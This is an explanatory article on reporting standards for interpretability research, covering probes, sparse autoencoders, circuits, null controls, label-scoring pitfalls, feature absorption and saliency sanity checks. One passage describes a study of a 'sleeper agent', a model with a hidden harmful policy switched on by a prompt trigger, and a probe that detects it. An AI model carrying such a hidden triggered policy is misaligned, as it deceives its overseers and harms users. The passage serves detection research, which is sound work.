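# Reporting standards for interpretability research: baselines, reproducibility and method artefacts

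## What do interpretability papers claim, and how can a claim be wrong?

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and which steps turn an input into an output. Engineers choose a network's design, data and training procedure. The procedure then sets the weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the steps, tries to work out what the weights do after training. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider a network understood when researchers can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. Researchers usually break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does,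 and test it.

Much can go wrong when a claim is tested. Several widely used methods return plausible findings from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a convincing finding may reflect little of what a trained model has learned. Readers can tell only by comparing the finding with results from a random network, a simpler method or a second run. Reporting standards, most of which are still proposals, specify which of these comparisons a paper should include and what its authors should release.

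### How researchers read and change a network

Most of this research concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers that later layers take as input. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, but found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They now usually look for a feature as a direction in the activation space.

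Suppose a researcher suspects that a model represents the difference between legal prose and other writing. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. She collects passages from contracts and court rulings, adds recipes and news reports for contrast, runs them all through the model and records the activations at, say, layer 12. She trains the probe on the activations from some of the passages and tests it on the rest.

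A probe finds only what its maker already had labels for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give the standard training objective, which the SAE minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-D(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right],\qquad z=E(h)$$

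Here $h$ is the activation, the encoder $E$ turns it into a longer list $z$, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The SAE could lower the penalty without making $z$ any sparser by shrinking every entry and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one.

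Each entry of $z$ is an unlabelled latent, a candidate for a feature. A person or a language model reads the texts on which the latent is most active and writes a label, in this case "legal language". To check the label, researchers have a language model use it to predict which texts activate the latent. The accuracy of those predictions is the automated interpretation score.

Probes and SAEs leave the model's computation unchanged, but other tools alter it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the legal latent's direction, for example, might make a story about a picnic start to sound like a lease. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or a value from another input to see what changes. Activation patching is a form of ablation that copies a value between two chosen runs. The researcher stores an activation while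 the model reads a lease, then puts it in the same place while the model reads a recipe. If the model then continues the recipe in the style of a lease, information that causes the difference in style passed through that place.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The components may be attention heads (which move information between tokens), MLP blocks (which transform information at each token) or SAE latents. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

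### Four claims about one latent

The weakest claim about legal language is that it can be decoded from layer 12. The evidence is a probe's accuracy on passages it wasn't trained on, plus some reason to think the probe found the property in the activations rather than memorising. One check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe can pass this check and still detect something that merely accompanies legal prose, such as long sentences or the word "shall". Low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple for how the model represents it.

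That the model uses the property is a further claim, and it needs an intervention. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the researcher can delete it from every activation:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

She then measures whether the model gets worse at predicting the next word of a contract, whether it gets worse by more than it does when she removes a random direction, and whether it still predicts recipes as well as before. A clear drop on contracts alone is good evidence that the model uses the direction. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the model may be using a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network. Steering is also incomplete evidence of use, because the model may not ordinarily rely on a direction that can push its output towards legalese.

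*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places decoding and use on different levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals. The paper warns that researchers may cite decodability, an association, as evidence for a claim about control. *Position* (2026) goes further and asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind every causal claim.

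A stronger claim is that a particular mechanism computes the property or acts on it. For example, a paper might claim that certain attention heads collect the defined terms of a contract, the legal latent becomes active in response, and later layers raise the probability of "hereinafter". This claim needs at least a test of necessity and a test of sufficiency. Suppose the full model scores 80 on completing legal clauses, but only 20 with the proposed circuit ablated. The circuit then accounts for three quarters of the score by the necessity measure. If the circuit alone scores 60 with everything else ablated, it also accounts for three quarters by the sufficiency measure. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both figures with those for random sets of components of the same size, and they report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Good results on both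 tests show only that these components matter. Claims about what each component does need separate tests, such as swapping one component's activation between two contracts and checking that the output changes as predicted.

Finally, a paper may claim that the finding is useful for a task, for instance that the latent picks out legal documents in a large archive. In one respect this is the most demanding claim, because the latent has to be compared with whatever else would do the job, including methods from outside interpretability such as a keyword search. But it does not depend on the claim about mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They took the difference between average activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such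 as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used that direction as a detector. This did not require knowing how the hidden policy worked. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. MacDiarmid and colleagues also argued that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so it is unclear how much the chosen direction contributed to the result.

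### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists met a similar problem earlier, and the problem in AI is named after their best-known demonstration of it. In 2009, Craig Bennett of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and three colleagues presented a conference poster about a dead Atlantic salmon. The salmon came from a fish market, and they scanned it an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. They then tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

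*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports that 16 of 8,064 voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. At this threshold, a voxel with no real response passes about once in a thousand tests, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. Because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, the false positives tend to form clusters that look like active regions. The researchers repeated the analysis with two standard corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive in the whole set of tests and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxel passed under either correction, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

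Most fMRI researchers already made such corrections. The full paper, Bennett, Baird and colleagues' *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, counted 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, or 74%, and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Bennett told Live Science that the poster was meant for the minority who did not. It later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a blog post, credits it with changing how researchers think about correction. (The poster mentions 15 photographs and the paper 48, a small reporting problem of its own.)

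The apparent brain activity was a method artefact, which is an apparent finding that comes from the method, the data or the selection of results, and not from the system under study. In interpretability, it would be a finding that does not come from the model's computation. A researcher who tests 16,000 latents for a correlation with legal text at p < 0.001 should expect about 16 to pass even if none is related to law. Bennett and colleagues distinguish this from a second error, in which a researcher selects voxels for their high correlation with something and then reports that same correlation as the result. The selection inflates the reported correlation. The same happens when someone picks the best-scoring latent out of thousands and reports its score on the texts used to pick it.

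### Estimation, fit, ambiguity and mismatch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) brings the comparison to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" in a narrow sense, for the case in which a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its opening experiment took BERT, an older language model, replaced all its weights with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. The researchers correlated the activations at each layer, along the directions in which they varied most, with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. (The paper's account of the original is slightly off: it has the salmon's voxels predicting emotional situations, whereas Bennett and colleagues compared photographs with rest.)

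The correlations and the probe went wrong in different ways, and the paper's most useful contribution is to divide such failures into four types. One type, estimation error, covers results that depend on chance because of too few texts, no correction for multiple tests, or a lucky seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or analysis). The correlations in random BERT belong here, and according to the paper, a standard correction should remove them. A legal latent that appears in one SAE but not in another trained on the same data with a different seed would also belong here.

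Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a model might handle statutes, contracts and judgments in three separate ways, so that no single direction covers legal language and the best latent misses half of it. More data will not fix this. Readers need to know the size of the remaining error, because the best latent found may still be a poor one.

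A claim can also be non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. If all the contrast texts were recipes and chat messages, then "legal language" and "formal written English" fit the latent's activity equally well. A few hundred academic articles might separate the two explanations, but a million more recipes would not. Circuits have another form of the problem. When a network has two routes to the same output and either is enough, a circuit made of one route can be as faithful as a circuit made of the other, and there is a short proof that choosing the smallest circuit does not always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a narrower class of admissible explanations for probes and SAEs, and more varied interventions for circuits.

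The last failure is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the paper claims. For example, the probe on random BERT might still show above-chance accuracy after a correction for multiple tests, because the words of a review are evidence of its sentiment and random layers do not erase all of that evidence. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from the network, but the network does not compute it, and above-chance accuracy is not evidence that it does. Causal methods can have the same problem, since the measured effect of ablating one component does not establish that the mechanism is located there.

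*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the common cause of the field's problems. When many explanations fit, a small change in data or settings can switch a method from one to another. The claim of a common cause seems too strong, because uncorrected multiple testing produces false findings even in problems that have a single right answer, as it did with the salmon. The paper also considers the objection that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. It replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is a good reply, and the four-way division does not depend on non-identifiability being the common cause. The paper exempts exploratory work from these tests because its purpose is to produce hypotheses.

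### Null controls, rival baselines and repetition

A null control, such as the salmon, is the same analysis run where the claimed structure cannot exist, for instance on random weights or with shuffled labels. It shows what the method returns when there is nothing to find, and a formal test can turn the comparison with random networks into a p-value. For the legal probe, 95% accuracy on the trained model is much stronger evidence that the model learned what the probe detects if the same probe reaches 55% on a random network than if it reaches 93%.

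A rival baseline is a simpler or established method given the same task, data and tuning effort. Rival baselines are easy to confuse with null controls. Barez and colleagues, who list missing baselines among the field's main weaknesses, put random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes into one step of their recommended protocol, although random directions are a null control and a supervised probe is a rival baseline. The legal latent could beat every random direction and still find fewer contracts than a keyword list. It would then carry information about legal language, but there would be no reason to use it to search the archive.

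Researchers can repeat a study in two ways to check whether its finding appears again. In a reproduction, someone reruns the original code on the original data. In a replication, someone tests the same claim with new code, new data or another model. Reproduction depends on the code, data, trained dictionaries, feature labels and circuits that the authors publish with the paper. Computer scientists often call these files artefacts too, but "released materials" avoids confusion with method artefacts.

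A successful repetition does not make up for a missing null control. Anyone who reran the uncorrected analysis on the salmon data would find the same 16 voxels, and a probe may well beat chance on one random network after another. Even together, null controls, rival baselines and repetition do not settle every ambiguity. A latent for formal English that has been mislabelled "legal language" could be absent from random networks, outperform a keyword list on an archive of contracts and recipes, and turn up again under every seed. To find the mistake, someone has to think of the label "formal English" and look for texts that fit only one of the two labels.

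## Do the examples and labels shown represent the feature?

To label a latent, a researcher usually runs a large corpus through the model and reads only the ten or twenty passages that activate the latent most strongly. A label such as "legal language" therefore rests on an extreme sample from one corpus. If the researcher publishes only the latents whose top passages share the clearest theme, readers can't tell how clear the theme was for the others.

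### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied this method to single neurons in BERT's last layer. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked what various songs mean. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date. The sentences from online novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Each list would support a confident label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

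To see how common this was, the researchers drew on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They made sets of ten sentences, using the top ten for each of 25 neurons, the top ten for each of 33 random directions in the activation space, and 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those with randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

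The result for random directions matters most because it is a null control. If almost any direction yields ten sentences with something in common, finding such a pattern for a neuron is little evidence that the neuron represents a concept. The patterns are real, since random sets of sentences rarely had one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of any direction tends to hold a cluster of them. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster lies at the far end when the dataset changes. Some trends along a neuron's direction were likewise confined to one dataset. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction in 27% of the word–neuron pairs tested in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia datasets, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both.

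This was a small study of one older model, and the annotators knew which dataset they were reading. Still, its advice to test every interpretation on several datasets is easy to follow. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect its findings, because it studies neurons that predict one particular next token and its top examples come from at least two parts of a varied corpus. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its peak only in one kind of text. Finding top examples in two parts of a corpus is a weak test, but a claim about one named token is easier to check than a claim about a theme.

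### How a label gets its score

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret, so language models now do most of the labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely copied version of the procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent, they showed a language model (the explainer) 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a label.

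Next, a language model acting as scorer received the label and a mix of passages. In the main comparisons, 100 of these activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 did not. In detection, the scorer predicts from the label alone whether each passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, an older test, the scorer predicts the activation at every token, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

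The choice of passages affects both the label and its score. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples were concise and ruled out non-activating passages well, but were much less accurate on passages that activated the latent weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A researcher who writes a label from the top examples and scores it on other top examples will not notice that it fails on weaker ones.

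### What a balanced test hides

Half of the passages in a balanced test activate the latent, but Paulo and colleagues put the figure for ordinary text below 0.01%. Suppose that a corpus of a million passages contains 10,000 legal ones, and that only 100 passages, all indemnity clauses, activate the latent. Given only indemnity clauses, the explainer writes "legal language". Suppose also that the scorer recognises legal text perfectly.

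All 100 activating passages in the test are legal, so the scorer gets them right. Of the 100 non-activating passages, about one will happen to be legal and the scorer will get it wrong, so the label scores about 99.5%.

| | Legal and activating | Legal but not activating | Share of legal passages that activate the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test (200 passages) | 100 | about 1 | 99% |
| Whole corpus (1,000,000 passages) | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

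The last column is the label's precision: of the passages that fit the label, the share that activate the latent. If $\pi$ is the share of all passages that activate the latent, $r$ the share of activating passages that fit the label, and $f$ the share of non-activating passages that also fit it, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

In both rows $r$ is 1 and $f$ is about 0.0099. Only $\pi$ differs, at 0.5 in the test and 0.0001 in the corpus. The correct label, "indemnity clauses", would score 100%, so a single passage accounts for the whole difference in score between it and a badly wrong label. In more than a third of such tests, none of the 100 non-activating passages would be legal, and the wrong label would score 100% too.

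Testing on passages in their natural proportions does not solve the problem if the score is still plain accuracy. A label that fits nothing would correctly predict that the latent does not activate on about 99.99% of passages. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore tests the scoring metrics, using missing and extra labels, and examines how the results depend on the rarity of the concept. A more direct remedy is to include non-activating passages that could expose the mistake, such as court rulings and statutes without an indemnity clause. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

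### Testing 300 labels in both directions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured how badly high-scoring labels can fail. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. About 1,700 of those labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues examined a random 300 of them.

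They tested each label in both directions. In one test, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put each one into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron became active. In the other, they collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the bad ones. Because they sought out passages that fit the label, they didn't have to rely on a random sample, where such passages may be rare.

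The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the text that fit a label did not activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for a mention of Wednesday, inactive for a mention of Thursday and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels did contain some information. But within this group, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), perhaps partly because all the labels had high simulation scores.

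This could happen because the original scoring used ten passages, five of them top examples and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. But Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label with a high score accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero.

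Some labels are also too vague to test. For example, it is hard to say whether a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers lasagne. More than 30% of the labels in the dataset contain the phrase "related to".

In the causal test, the researchers checked whether neurons with a given label carry the concept the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. The researchers used activation patching to replace the activations of a group of neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the output should change to 2001. They set up similar tasks for other numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and chose the neurons in three ways: by their labels, at random, and by how closely their activity followed the relevant words.

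Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activity did far better than either. This means some neurons carried the information, but the labels were a poor way to find them. No single neuron changed the answer in any task.

These error rates are for neurons in an older model and shouldn't be applied to SAE latents, whose labels score much higher in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Some latents may also be easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. A low score may therefore mean that the label describes the latent's inputs when its effects would be simpler to describe.

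### Feature absorption

A latent that seems to track a feature accurately can still fail to activate on some examples of it. Suppose an SAE has one latent for legal language and another for leases. Since every lease is a legal text, both should be active on a lease. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that the sparsity penalty discourages this. The SAE can use fewer active latents by building the legal direction into the lease latent and leaving the legal latent inactive on leases. They call this feature absorption.

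Let $s$ and $w$ be orthogonal unit vectors for legal language and leases, so that the activation on a lease is $s+w$. With two separate latents, each at strength 1, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly and incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the lease latent's direction is instead $(s+w)/\sqrt2$, that latent alone at strength $\sqrt2$ also gives a perfect reconstruction, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The legal latent still responds to contracts and court rulings, so its top examples look as clean as before.

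Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect in a small SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, the latent for the second stopped responding wherever the first was present.

They then looked for absorption in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The task was to identify a word's first letter, which is known for every token. Latent 6510 in one SAE seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", activated instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar as latent 6510's to the "starts with S" direction found with a probe, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much information about the letter. Ablating latent 1085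 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared.

They found some absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. They consider their count conservative because it includes only cases where the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent had a dominant effect. However, they set the thresholds by inspecting the data, and the evidence from language models comes from spelling tasks. It is less clear how often latents for broader concepts, such as legal language, miss cases in this way.

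Absorption matters most for papers that report only how often the concept is present when a latent is active. Chanin and colleagues treat the latent as a classifier for the concept, so their precision is the share of activating tokens that start with S, and their recall is the share of S-words that activate the latent. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a classifier for the neuron's activity, so the two terms swap meanings. Papers should therefore state in words what each percentage is a percentage of.

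A legal latent could have 100% precision, as Chanin and colleagues define it, and still miss every lease. A reader could then infer that a passage is legal when the latent activates, but not that it is free of legal language when the latent is inactive. Searching an archive or monitoring a model for deception requires the second kind of inference. A researcher who ablates the latent and sees no change on leases could also wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept there. Comparing SAEs on precision alone would favour the sparsest ones, which tended to have high precision but low recall. Chanin and colleagues note that most earlier work looked mainly at top examples, and that several of the more rigorous studies measured only precision.

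*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests recall without using a label. It collects 15 texts that activate a latent, has a language model write similar ones, and measures the share of new texts that also activate the latent. Some latents that seemed to have a clear meaning scored poorly. In preliminary trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the latent when the language model was also shown the latent's automated label, which suggests that some labels were misleading.

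### Scores that change with the sample

Recent work shows that automated interpretation scores also depend heavily on which texts the researcher happens to draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored latents repeatedly in SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

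$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance from stable differences between latents. The second term in the denominator is the variance in a single latent's score between runs. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and values near or below zero mean the scores barely distinguish one latent from another. Purity, the fourth test in the table, measures whether a latent's strongest activations are confined to the concept in its label.

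| What changed (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

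Rewording a label made little difference except in fuzzing, but drawing a new sample from the same corpus substantially changed latents' scores on every test. Average scores hid these changes. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora while individual latents' scores rose and fell. After a new draw, the ten best latents by simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random lists would, or less. A paper that shows its ten highest-scoring latents may therefore be showing latents that ranked highest by chance in one sample.

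Together, the choices in the scoring procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. A small difference between two SAEs scored on a single draw is therefore weak evidence that one is more interpretable.

Some of the instability across corpora may be genuine, because a latent for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. This doesn't explain instability across new draws from one corpus. ICC can also be low when all the latents have similar scores. The experiments used one layer per model, one scorer and at most 267 latents per condition, and van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for every setup.

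Their verdict on fuzzing seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing, out of five tests, agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over 81 labels. Both findings may be right, because a test that agrees with people on one set of texts may give a different score on another. *FADE* (2025) reports that methods relying on a single measure often give incomplete or misleading labels. It combines four measures, including one of the feature's causal role in the model's output. Different measures can expose different faults in a label, but each still needs repeated draws.

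### What to show, and when selected examples are enough

An adequate report first explains how the researchers found the latent. A paper on legal language might state that its SAE has 16,000 latents, that 13,000 were active often enough to score, and that the researchers read 60 chosen at random and 15 found by searching for legal text. It would then show some of the 60 alongside the legal latent. The number left out matters because filters can exclude a large share of latents. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten activating examples, they lost 51% of their latents on Apertus. In one large SAE studied by Paulo and colleagues, 15% of latents were never active in 10 million tokens.

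For the legal latent, readers need passages from the whole activation range and from more than one corpus, as well as legal passages that don't activate it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend testing on random or complete slices of the data and reporting the negative cases. For SAEs, they also recommend checking recall and intervening to find out whether absorption explains the misses. A paper reporting the latent should give precision and recall, the proportion of activating passages in the test, and the spread of scores over several draws. If researchers picked the latent for its high score, they should score it again on fresh texts. Even a stable score needs a null control, since latents from untrained networks and random dictionaries can also score highly.

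An unselected sample is easy to show. Paulo and colleagues picked four tokens from one sentence and displayed randomly chosen latents that were strongly active on them, with two scores for each. One label, for feminine pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 and 0.88. Another, "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 and 0.57. Because the latents were chosen at random, a reader learns more about the typical label from these two than from a page of excellent ones.

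There is a reasonable case for using selected examples in early work. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, point out that young sciences often begin with qualitative findings, such as the discovery of cells, which came long before anyone counted white blood cells. Lan and colleagues, who want firmer standards, agree that a new field benefits from a free-form start. A well-chosen example can show that something is worth looking for, and requiring error rates for every latent would slow that search. But the example only supports the claim that such a latent may exist. It doesn't show how many latents are like it. Even that claim should hold up in a second sample. People kept finding cells when they looked at other tissues, but the song pattern in neuron 221 disappeared when the researchers changed the dataset.

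## Does the method find the same structure in an untrained network?

A latent's label can score well on fresh texts from several corpora and still describe something the model never learned. Researchers can check for this by repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. In a well-known early example from research on image classifiers, several popular methods gave much the same explanation whether or not the network had learned anything.

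### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "junco" (a small bird) would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter the gradient to get a cleaner picture, as guided backpropagation does by discarding negative values as it works back through the network. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird seemed to explain the answer "junco" well.

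In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on a large collection of photographs, with random ones, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights remained. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

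Plain gradient maps changed as weights were randomised, as they should, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Someone using guided backpropagation to debug a faulty classifier would therefore see much the same map as for a working one.

For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The bird's outline stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their values stayed similar. But when the researchers also considered whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods in effect multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

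In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but their integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for genuine explanations.

An edge detector, which involves no model or training, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues derived why this happens in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes where the image has an edge, so the map highlights edges even if the network is untrained. The researchers accept that such a map may contain some information about the architecture, but it can't explain what a particular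 network learned.

Later work found that the test's outcome also depends on its set-up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the method of randomising the weights affects the outcome. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the choice of images does too. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the test on these images.

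This is a fair criticism of using the original test to rank methods. If a photograph contains only one prominent object, a good map and an edge detector may both outline it, so the comparison can't tell them apart. But the criticism doesn't help someone who has only a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph and wants to know what the classifier learned.

### Probes and random labels

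A probe may score highly because it memorised the task with little help from the activations, or because it read information that was in the activations before the network was trained. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a control for memorisation. They studied ELMo, an older language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

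"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag. If "cat" is tagged as a past-tense verb, it keeps that tag in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

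A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's high accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any tagging of the vocabulary. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not consistently help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

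Selectivity assumes that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its results conflicted. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The activations may also help with the control task, since each random tag belongs to a particular word and the activations carry information about which word they represent. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer but 65.2% with its second, so the score depends on the activations too.

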